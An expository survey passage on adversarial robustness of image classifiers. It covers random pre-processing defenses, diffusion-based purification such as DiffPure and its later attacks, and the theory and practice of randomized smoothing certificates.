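In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that randomness in most published defenses does not force attackers to use special methods, despite what the work on BaRT might suggest. They repeated earlier attacks on five defenses with a single random draw per step instead of an average over many, and adjusted only settings such as the number and size of the steps. The table compares the number of gradients each attack computed and its success rate.

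| Defense | Gradients, averaged attack | Success | Gradients, one draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random dropping of neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Activation function with jumps | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for adversarial images | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

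The first two defenses classify a randomly transformed image. The statistical test also adds random noise, but uses it to check whether the prediction is suspiciously stable. The activation function with jumps is not random, but earlier attackers had averaged gradients over random nearby images to attack it despite the jumps.

With 200 steps and one random draw per step, an attack on random resizing uses at most 200 of the 12,528 combinations, or 1.6%, and still breaks the defense on every image. An ordinary attack can do this because it already averages over the draws across its steps. The parts of the gradient that depend on the draw partly cancel, while the part that all draws share accumulates in δ. Averaging over several draws at each step helped only when the randomness was heavier, for example with strong Gaussian noise.

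### Robustness that comes from added errors

An ordinary network misclassifies many heavily transformed images, so defenders train it on transformed images until it learns to ignore the transformations. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. A classifier is *invariant* to a set of transformations if it gives t(x) the same class as x for every transformation t in the set and every image x. If the invariance is perfect and extends to adversarial images, the defended system makes the same predictions as the undefended one, so the transformations provide no protection.

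They prove a version of this trade-off for inputs that are single numbers. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1 centered on the class's value. An attacker can shift an input by up to ε. The best undefended classifier returns the sign of the input x. It is correct with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Under attack, it is correct only if x is more than ε from zero on the correct side, which has probability Φ(1 − ε), or about 0.691 for ε = 0.5.

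Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of *correctly classified* inputs that remain correct under attack. For the undefended classifier that is 0.691/0.841 ≈ 0.822. (The robust accuracy used elsewhere counts all inputs, and would be 0.691.)

The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to each input. This moves the class centers to 0 and 2 and raises the variance to 2. The defender then goes through three stages:

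1. *No retraining.* The classifier still uses zero as its threshold. It gets half of class −1 right and Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921 of class +1, so its accuracy is 0.711. Under attack the two shares fall to Φ(−0.5/√2) ≈ 0.362 and Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ 0.856, an average of 0.609.
2. *Training on transformed inputs.* The classifier learns to put its threshold at 1, halfway between the new centers. Its accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.760, or Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.638 under attack.
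3. *Majority vote.* The system classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The noise now pushes equally often to either side of the threshold, so with enough copies the vote agrees with the sign of x. The defended classifier has become the undefended one.

| Stage | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
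| No retraining | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| After training | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| After majority vote | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

The first stage looks the most robust in the last column, although that stage gives the fewest correct answers under attack. The defense misclassifies many inputs even without an attack, and the measure excludes those inputs. Most of the remaining correct answers are in class +1, which the noise has shifted away from the threshold. A classifier that always answers +1 would score a perfect 1.0 in this column, with an accuracy of 0.5.

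*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves that, with ε and the noise variance both fixed at 1, the robustness the defense provides strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant, first through training and then through voting. The share of clean accuracy that survives the attack falls from 70.4% to 65.8% and then to 59.4%. Accuracy under attack is exactly 0.5 at all three stages, so the less invariant classifiers appear better protected only because their clean accuracy is lower.

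This setting is very simple, and the theorem does not carry over directly to deep networks. A real transformation such as compression can discard part of the attacker's shift, which the noise here leaves intact. Much of the first-stage loss occurs because the noise has a mean of 1, which the original classifier was not built for. More importantly, the undefended classifier is already the best possible one here, and a vote over noisy copies reproduces it. The theorem does not rule out that such a vote would give a different and steadier answer for a deep network, whose output can change erratically near an image.

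The experiments are better evidence about actual defenses. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images before a ResNet-34 classified them, and took a majority vote over 500 random draws. They limited the attack to ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. Before further training, the transformations lowered both the network's accuracy and the attack's success rate. After training on transformed images, accuracy recovered to more than 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Gao and colleagues did not test all 25 transformations because training would have taken too much computation, but their result for this reduced BaRT agrees with what Sitawarin and colleagues found when they attacked nearly the full set.

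Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility that randomness can be useful. They suggest looking for defenses whose randomness disturbs only adversarial inputs, or defenses that split a task into independent parts that an attacker must defeat separately. A speech recognition system, for example, could use different ranges of sound frequencies.

### Attackers with few queries

Randomness can still hinder an attacker who can't see the network's weights and can only submit images and read the scores. Such an attacker makes small changes to an image and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. If the transformation also makes the score vary at random, one query no longer shows whether a change helped. When the random variation is ten times as large as the effect of the change, the attacker must average at least a hundred queries to reduce the variation to the size of that effect.

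Defenders still use this approach. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes random preprocessing as one of two ways to mislead such attackers without retraining the network. The other is to alter the scores after the prediction, which does not change the predicted class, whereas preprocessing can cause errors on ordinary images.

Gao and colleagues concede that random transformations make attacks harder for someone with few queries or little knowledge of the defense. But they add that an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the system's responses and then do the averaging on their own computer. In a plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report finding no evidence that such defenses, other than randomized smoothing, work against white-box attackers.

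A service that limits queries might reasonably accept this partial protection, but the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues similarly object to claims of robustness based on how much computation an attack takes. They argue that a system is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### The bound that is missing

A certificate for a random defense has to concern probabilities. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f(T(x)) is class c, and let the system return the class with the highest probability. Certifying a prediction requires a proof that no allowed change to x makes another class the most probable. If "panda" has probability 0.80 and no x′ in the ball changes any class's probability by more than 0.25, then "panda" still has probability at least 0.55 and remains the prediction.

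Comparing the distributions of T(x) and T(x′) can give such a bound without any knowledge of f. If the two overlap heavily, f receives nearly the same mixture of inputs in both cases, so its answers can't change much. No class probability can change by more than the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

This bound guarantees nothing for random resizing and padding. T(x) is one of 12,528 images. If the attacker changes one pixel of x by one brightness level, the change normally appears in all 12,528 new images, so the old and new sets share no images. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows "panda" to fall from 0.80 to 0. One could still try to prove that f is robust on each of the 12,528 versions separately, but that proof would depend only on f, not on the randomness. BaRT sometimes adds noise,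 which creates some overlap, but its designers gave no bound on that overlap.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defenses rarely benefit from randomness unless they include it in a principled way. For a certificate, this means choosing a random distribution that changes by a calculable amount when the input shifts. Gaussian noise added to every pixel has this property. If an attacker shifts an image x by a small ℓ2 distance to x′, the distributions of noisy images around x and x′ still largely overlap, and a formula gives the exact overlap.

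## Purifying images with a diffusion model

Gaussian noise makes an attacked image harder to distinguish from the original, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. A *diffusion model* is a neural network that removes such noise step by step. Placing one in front of a classifier combines random noise with an older idea, *adversarial purification*, in which an image is returned to the set of natural images before it is classified.

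Natural images make up a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixel values. Purification relies on the hypothesis that an attacker's changes push an image slightly outside this set. A generative model, which learns what natural images look like from many examples, might then move it back. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

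PixelDefend, a defense accepted at ICLR 2018, uses a generative model, PixelCNN, to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. They dismissed attacks through the purification step because the gradient vanishes over such a long computation. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it with an approximate gradient, accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

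Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For each input, it searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input and classifies G(z) instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images of MNIST digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would have returned these images unchanged, and the classifier would have mislabeled them. The real search is imperfect and altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, which used approximate gradients, succeeded on only 45% of the images. Much of the remaining robustness therefore came from errors in the search rather than from the idea behind the defense.

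### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models generate much better images than these earlier models, so they seemed better suited to purification. To train one, researchers add a known amount of noise to ordinary images and have the network predict that noise. The trained network can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps.

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses only the last part of this process:

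1. *Add noise.* DiffPure adds noise to the input x up to a chosen time t\*, where time 0 means no noise and time 1 means almost pure noise. The result is √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* grows.
2. *Remove it.* The learned reverse process runs from t\* back to 0. A small step of length h turns the current image x into x + ½βh · (x + 2s) + √(βh) · z′. Here β is the noise rate at that time and z′ is fresh noise. The network supplies s, its estimate of the *score*, which is the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest.
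3. *Classify.* An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Suppose that α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and each value receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 brightness steps. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 steps, so the noise should drown out the attack. But too much noise erases the object in the picture, so t\* has to be a compromise. Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 in their main CIFAR-10 test and 0.15 on ImageNet.

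### What the theorems establish

Nie and colleagues prove that noise brings clean and attacked images closer together as distributions. If p_t and q_t are the distributions of clean and attacked images after noise up to time t, then

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0.

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

The same inequality holds for any two starting distributions, even if p consists of panda images and q of gibbon images, because enough noise makes all images look alike. The theorem also gives no value for the divergence at the chosen t\*.

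Even zero divergence between the clean and attacked distributions would not guarantee that any attacked image is classified correctly. Suppose each "image" is a single number, with half at −0.1 in class A and half at 0.1 in class B. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.2 can swap the two groups. The clean and attacked distributions are then identical, but a classifier that was correct on every clean image misclassifies every attacked one.

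Proving a guarantee for one image requires comparing the distribution of noisy versions of x with that of x′. If α = 0.9 and the attacker has moved all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps, the two distributions hardly overlap, with a total variation distance above 0.999999. Although the noise hides the change to any one pixel value, the pattern of changes across all of them remains detectable.

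A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. If the network's score estimates are bounded in size, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C + a term that grows with the score bound and t\*,

where δ is the attacker's change and C is larger than √(2d) for an image with d values. This limit is never below ‖δ‖, so it can't show that purification brings the image closer to the original. It is also very loose. In the CIFAR-10 example, the middle term alone exceeds 26, while the attacker's change is at most about 3.5 long on the same scale. A guarantee would then require a proof that the classifier gives one answer throughout that much larger ball, and Nie and colleagues use ordinary classifiers without any such proof.

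### Better gradients

The original DiffPure paper tested the defense on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attacker knew everything except the random draws and used AutoAttack, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best earlier network of the same size trained on adversarial examples without extra data.

The attack needs a gradient that passes back through every denoising step, but storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Storing only the image at each step and recomputing everything else one step at a time takes longer but can give the exact gradient.

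Three later evaluations used stronger attacks and arrived at almost the same figure:

- *DiffAttack* (2023), which also tries to disturb the intermediate images, reduced accuracy to 46.88%.
- *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended projected gradient descent with full gradients averaged over random draws. Its estimate was 46.84%, according to Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.
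- *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83%.

Both tests used the same threat model, in which attackers had the same knowledge and the same limit on how much they could change an image, so the original figure of 70.64% was too high for DiffPure's accuracy under attack.

The gap between random and deterministic purification also shrank. Nie and colleagues had tested a version whose reverse process adds no fresh noise. Its accuracy under attack was only 39.86%, 31 percentage points below the random version, and they suggested that it was weaker because it was less random. *ADBM* reports 41.21% for a deterministic reverse process and 45.83% for a random one. This gap of less than 5 points suggests that the randomness had mostly hindered the original attack.

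### If the attacker knows the random draws

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the noise values that the purifier would use, which makes the purifier a deterministic function. Yuezhang and Wei report that the purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.8%.

The 16.8% applies to a system whose random seed the attacker has learned. The standard white-box threat model does not allow the attacker to know the seed, so this figure does not correct the 46%. When the attacker knew only the noise added in the first stage, a purifier with a random reverse process kept much of its robustness, but one with a deterministic reverse process lost nearly all of it.

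Yuezhang and Wei ran a similar experiment with their own purifier. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the random draws, 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew them. They call the last figure the purifier's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients. As evidence, they report that the changes the attack found for two different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08. The change found by averaging over draws had a correlation of 0.17 with the one found for a particular set.

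Their evidence shows that an attacker who doesn't know the noise draws perturbs the image in a different direction, but it doesn't show that a better attack could avoid this. If the system draws fresh noise each time, the attacker needs a single perturbation that works for most draws, and the perturbation ball may not contain one. Some of the extra robustness measured when the attacker doesn't know the draws could therefore be real protection, as long as the attacker gets only one try.

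### Sending the same image again

Many systems let an attacker submit the same image repeatedly, as a spammer can with a filter, and a random purifier treats it differently each time. If an image fools the system with probability p per submission, it gets through at least once in n submissions with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 89% for p = 0.2 and n = 10. A test that purified each such image only once would measure about 80% accuracy.

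The evaluation of DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, accounts for this *resubmission risk* by counting an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right after each of ten separate purifications. The attack concentrates on the random draws that seem vulnerable, on the theory that gradients from the others mislead the search. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.66% at 8/255.

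Kassis and colleagues found faults in the gradient code of earlier evaluations, DiffHammer's included. In some of them, for example, rounding could make the network run at slightly different times when computing the image and when computing the gradient. They wrote a corrected version and repeated the attacks on 256 images. They also tested a majority vote over ten purified copies of the image. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy:

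| Attack | All ten correct, earlier code | All ten correct, corrected code | Majority of ten, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack with full gradients | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Without an attack, DiffPure scored 89.06% when all ten answers had to be correct and 91.02% with a majority vote. The improvement in the first row is not due to the gradients alone, because the attack also changed, from projected gradient descent for the earlier figure to AutoAttack for the new one.

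Kassis and colleagues conclude that the specialized attacks add nothing once the gradients are accurate, and they attribute small differences in the middle column to chance. But in that column, DiffHammer leads the standard attack by 18 of the 256 images, which is rather large for chance. With a majority vote, the lead shrinks to three images.

The corrected code measured 48.05% accuracy for DiffPure with only one purification per attacked image and ten attack steps, close to the earlier estimates of about 46%. DiffPure's accuracy under the same ℓ∞ limit can thus be near 48% or 17%, depending on whether the attacker gets one try or ten.

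Majority voting makes resubmission less useful because the answer varies less between submissions. The attacker must also fool many purifications at once, which explains the higher accuracy in the last column. Voting requires ten purifications per image and has no proof of robustness. Kassis and colleagues note that certified versions need thousands of noisy copies and cover only small ℓ2 changes.

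### Attacking the denoiser itself

The theory behind purification assumes that the score network is accurate on every image it receives. Kassis and colleagues object that this network has exploitable errors like any other. An attacker can use the gradient through the whole system to steer the denoising process, so that the purifier produces an image of the wrong class. They state this as a theorem, which describes what the attack optimizes. The evidence for how often the attack succeeds comes from their experiments.

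MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, shows how much accurate gradients can matter. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Computing a gradient with respect to the input therefore means differentiating through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software does not compute by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When an attack used the missing gradients, only 2.73% of the images were classified correctly in all 128 purifications, and 25.78% were classified correctly by a majority vote over 128 copies.

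Kassis and colleagues then changed the threat model with a *low-frequency attack*, which makes smooth changes across groups of neighboring pixels. Standard attacks often change neighboring pixels in different directions, and the purifier's noise easily masks those changes. The low-frequency attack limits the change by LPIPS rather than ℓ∞ distance. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

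With a majority vote over 128 copies, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 3.13% with another. On ImageNet, with a vote over fewer copies, it kept 0% with all three classifiers. These results suggest that purification doesn't protect against every change too subtle for people to notice. They don't show that DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 is near zero, because the attacker could change some pixel values by more than that.

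### Later purifiers

*ADBM*, a later purification defense, trains a diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into their clean originals, instead of using a model trained only on clean images. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists ADBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.51% at 8/255 under an attack that averages approximate gradients over random draws. But it lists DiffPure at 81.40% under the same kind of attack, and full gradients reduce DiffPure to about 46%. ADBM's 70.51% is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand DiffHammer or DiffBreak.

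TARO has better evidence. It adjusts the image repeatedly, moving it towards a target that it computes by denoising the current image at two or more noise levels. Denoising after heavy noise gives a coarse version u_c, which has lost much of the attack along with some detail. Denoising after light noise gives a fine version u_f, which keeps more of both. The target for two levels is

u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c).

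At γ = 1 the target is the fine version. In tests with an ℓ∞ limit, TARO did best at γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions.

Wesego and Rooshenas report that the basic version of TARO reached 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 20 steps of projected gradient descent with averaging over draws. This attack only approximated the gradient through TARO's repeated adjustments. AutoAttack, run through the full process on 128 images, reduced accuracy to 71.09%. A variant that includes a learned model of typical adversarial changes kept 87.50%. Against DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, the same variant kept 90.10%, while standard diffusion purifiers kept 0%.

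They took more care with these tests than the designers of many earlier defenses. They attacked the purifier and classifier together, and they checked whether a step that blocks gradients inside TARO was responsible for its robustness. Removing that step lowered accuracy by only one to two percentage points. The results deserve to be taken seriously, though there are reasons for caution:

- The basic version lost 17 points when the attack used the full process, much as DiffPure lost accuracy under better gradients.
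- The low-frequency test covered 64 images. The variant's accuracy was only about 2.5 points below its accuracy on unaltered images in another test, so the attack hardly worked at all. Either the defense is very strong or the attack needs more adaptation to TARO.
- In the tests with projected gradient descent, the defense also used 20 random draws per image. The resulting accuracy does not show how often at least one of several separate submissions would succeed.

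Other researchers could settle some of this with further tests, such as raising the attacker's limit to see whether accuracy falls to zero. Passing those tests would still not prove the defense robust. DiffPure's 70.64% also came from the strongest attack its designers could run.

Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could use a partly secret random process. This looks less promising because the transfer attacks of Wang and colleagues needed no access to the purifier under attack.

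### Compression instead of removal

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves an attacked image further from its clean original, even though it is meant to undo the attacker's changes. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance between the two was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Purification made the attacked images more similar to clean images as a group, but the degree of similarity did not reliably predict robustness across purifiers.

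They then took many slightly altered copies of one image, all about 1.0 from their center, and purified them. When each copy received different random draws, the purified images were about 3.28 from their center. When all copies received the same draws, the purified images were only 0.24 from their center, which was near the purified version of the clean image rather than the clean image itself. The random noise thus moves an image much further than the attacker does, in a direction the attacker can't predict. For any given draws, the purifier shrinks the differences between altered copies to about a quarter of their original size.

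This shrinkage accounts for most of the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the random draws. With 10 noise steps, Yuezhang and Wei's purifier reduced differences to 0.552 of their original size, and accuracy was 0.1%. With 100 steps, the factor was 0.231 and accuracy was 23.7%. With 150 steps, the factor was 0.201 and accuracy was 35.3%.

Yuezhang and Wei's factor of 0.231 is an average over random changes, so it does not bound the Lipschitz constant L, a similar but worst-case measure that one would need to extend a classifier's certificate to the whole system. Their analysis indicates that purifiers shrink changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserve changes that lead from one natural image to another, because these carry the content of the picture. An attacker can therefore use directions in which the shrinkage is weak. The ordinary classifier behind the purifier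 also has no certified radius to enlarge. Certificates do exist for systems with diffusion denoisers, but they rest on Gaussian noise and a majority vote and need no bound on the denoiser's behavior.

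## Gaussian noise and a majority vote: randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. Write f for that network, the *base classifier*, and z for the noise, a list of independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest.

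If f labels 80% of the noisy copies of x "panda", then g(x) is "panda", whatever f returns for x itself. As in DiffPure, the noise is meant to drown out the attacker's much smaller change. Cohen and colleagues also calculate how much a shift in the image can change the vote, which gives a certificate.

### From added noise to a proof

Defenses from 2017 and 2018 already classified noisy copies of an image, but their designers proved nothing about them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof. It used *differential privacy*, a theory of how to publish statistics from a database without revealing any one person's record. The publisher adds enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixel values as the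 records.

Let T be a step that adds random noise. It has the privacy property, with constants a and b, if

P(T(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^a · P(T(x′) ∈ S) + b

for every set S and every two images x and x′ within a chosen distance L. Anything computed from T(x) alone inherits this bound, including the class that f returns. Suppose f returns class A with probability p_A and its closest rival with probability p_B. An attacker can then push p_A no lower than (p_A − b)/e^a, and p_B no higher than e^a · p_B + b. The prediction is safe if the first number exceeds the second:

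p_A > e^(2a) · p_B + (1 + e^a) · b.

Their defense, PixelDP, can add the noise to the image or to the output of an early layer of the network. In the second case, the layers before the noise must limit how much they amplify a change to the image. Lecuyer and colleagues applied PixelDP to Google's Inception network on ImageNet and describe it as the first certified defense to work at that scale.

The radius proved using differential privacy is much smaller than it needs to be. The usual formula for Gaussian noise in differential privacy is σ = L · √(2 ln(1.25/b)) / a, with a no larger than 1. If σ = 0.5 and f labels 98.9% of the noisy copies "panda", the best choice of a and b gives a radius of L ≈ 0.28.

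Total variation distance gives a guarantee for Gaussian noise, though it gave none for random resizing. If the attacker moves the image by δ, the distance between the two noise distributions is 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1. The attacker has to lower the share for "panda" by 48.9 percentage points to reach 50%, which is impossible while this distance is below 0.489, or until ‖δ‖ reaches about 0.66. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius provable from the vote shares alone, which is 1.15 in this example.

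### The worst possible base classifier

Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is larger than p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A at every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29. The other classes together have probability at most 1 − p_A, and using that value for p_B gives the simpler formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

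The proof for two classes starts with a fixed change δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape, moved by δ. The classifier f assigns class A to at least a share p_A of the first cloud. The next step is to find the smallest share of the second cloud that any f meeting this constraint could assign to class A.

At a point y, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

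exp( δ·(y − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far y lies from x in the direction of δ. The opponent has to assign class A to points that make up p_A of the first cloud, and wants them to make up as little as possible of the second. So the opponent starts with the points where the ratio is lowest, which lie furthest in the direction opposite δ, and adds points in order of increasing ratio until they make up p_A of the first cloud. Class A then covers everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, a region called a *half-space*. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, shows that no other region with the same share of the first cloud has a smaller share of the second.

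The rest is a calculation along a single line. Measure positions along δ from x, in units of σ. The first cloud follows a standard normal distribution, so the boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(p_A). The center of the second cloud lies at ‖δ‖/σ. Class A's share of the second cloud is therefore

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is more than half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the panda example, the boundary is 2.29 units from x, or 1.15 in pixel values, and the vote flips when the center of the cloud crosses it.

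With more classes, the opponent also gives the runner-up class the region furthest forward along δ. That class's share of the second cloud is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and setting this equal to the top class's share gives the general formula. If "panda" has 80% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.62. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining 20%, the radius is 0.42.

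The proof holds for any base classifier f, regardless of its depth or training, and f can even be random. You can therefore put any transformation, such as JPEG compression, quilting or a denoiser, between the noise and the network, and the theorem still applies because the two together form another base classifier. If the transformation comes before the noise, the proof again needs a bound on how much the transformation can amplify a change to the input.

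Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, there is a half-space classifier that has the same vote shares but whose vote changes under δ. Networks are rarely this worst case, so g may well be robust beyond R, but proving it would take more information about f. If f is linear, g makes the same predictions as f, and R is the exact distance to the boundary, so the certificate measures robustness that f already had. This agrees with the robustness–invariance theorem of Gao and colleagues, in which the vote reproduces the undefended classifier.

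Salman and colleagues give a shorter proof. They show that, for every class c and every f, Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + z) = c)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ as a function of x. Adding δ to x can therefore lower this value for class A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise it for any other class by at most the same amount, so class A keeps the highest value as long as ‖δ‖ < R.

### Certifying one image

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling:

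1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class, A.
2. Classify n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the value of p_A at which a count this high or higher would have probability α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

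The second step needs new copies because A was chosen for getting the most votes among the first 100, so its share of those votes tends to be too high.

The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Votes for A | Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,300 | 100,000 | 0.498 | abstains |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
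| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

When the vote is unanimous, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. A classifier that always returns "panda" is robust to any change, yet 100,000 noisy copies certify it only to a radius of 1.91, and ten times as many add only 0.27. Each noise level therefore has a maximum certifiable radius, beyond which certified accuracy is zero however good the network is.

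### What has to hold in use

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the deployed system has to return the result of the vote. The base classifier is as fragile as before. The noise must follow the distribution in the proof, and the noisy copies must be independent, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independence. The error probability α applies to one run of the procedure. With α = 0.1%, running it ten times on an image and keeping the largest radius raises the limit on the probability of a false certificate to about 1%.

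A system that only needs a prediction can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns the most common class if its lead is unlikely to be chance, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, was right 65% of the time and abstained on 12% of images. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the smoothed classifier abstain much more often. Near the edge of the certified ball, "panda" may have barely more than half the votes, and a sample of the votes then shows no clear winner. The defender can guard against this by certifying a smaller ball in which "panda" keeps at least 60% of the votes. The same calculation as before gives a radius of σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)), which is 1.02 in the panda example instead of 1.15. With 1,000 copies, a 60% share almost never leads to an abstention.

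Resubmitting an image can also help an attacker, as it did against DiffPure. Each time, the procedure has a probability of up to α of returning a class other than g(x). Over 1,000 independent submissions at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 63%. This worst case applies to images where the vote is nearly tied. If "panda" has 60% of the votes, the chance is negligible.

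### Training a network for the vote

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 128 brightness steps out of 255, and clean training photographs contain nothing like it. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with the same noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for a related method that uses Laplace noise and measures changes by the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the method's certified accuracy is 12.8% without noisy training and 60.4% with it.

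Salman and colleagues improved the base classifier by training it on adversarial examples for the *smoothed* classifier. Finding these requires care about the order of two operations. If F(x + z) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on one noisy copy, their attack maximizes

−log E[F(x + z)],

the error of the average. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximizing E[−log F(x + z)], the average of the errors, and found the resulting attacks ineffective.

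Suppose one change to the image gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 on four noisy copies, and another gives it 0.4 on all four. The average error is 2.38 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, so an attack that maximizes the average error would produce the first change. But the average probability in that case is 0.675, and the network still classifies three of the four copies correctly. With the second change, the correct class loses if a single other class has the remaining 0.6. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on random transformations averaged the scores before computing the error for the same reason.

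During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the network's average output from one to eight noisy copies of each image, used that estimate to find an adversarial image, and trained the network on that image with noise added. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier worked noticeably less well because it does not prepare the network for the noise. The training method comes with no guarantee, but the certificates still hold because the theorem applies to any network.

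### Choosing the noise for each image

A small σ gives high accuracy but small certified radii, and a large σ gives the opposite. The best compromise differs from image to image, but choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the proof. The proof assumes the same σ for the original and altered images, and an attacker's slight change to the image may change σ.

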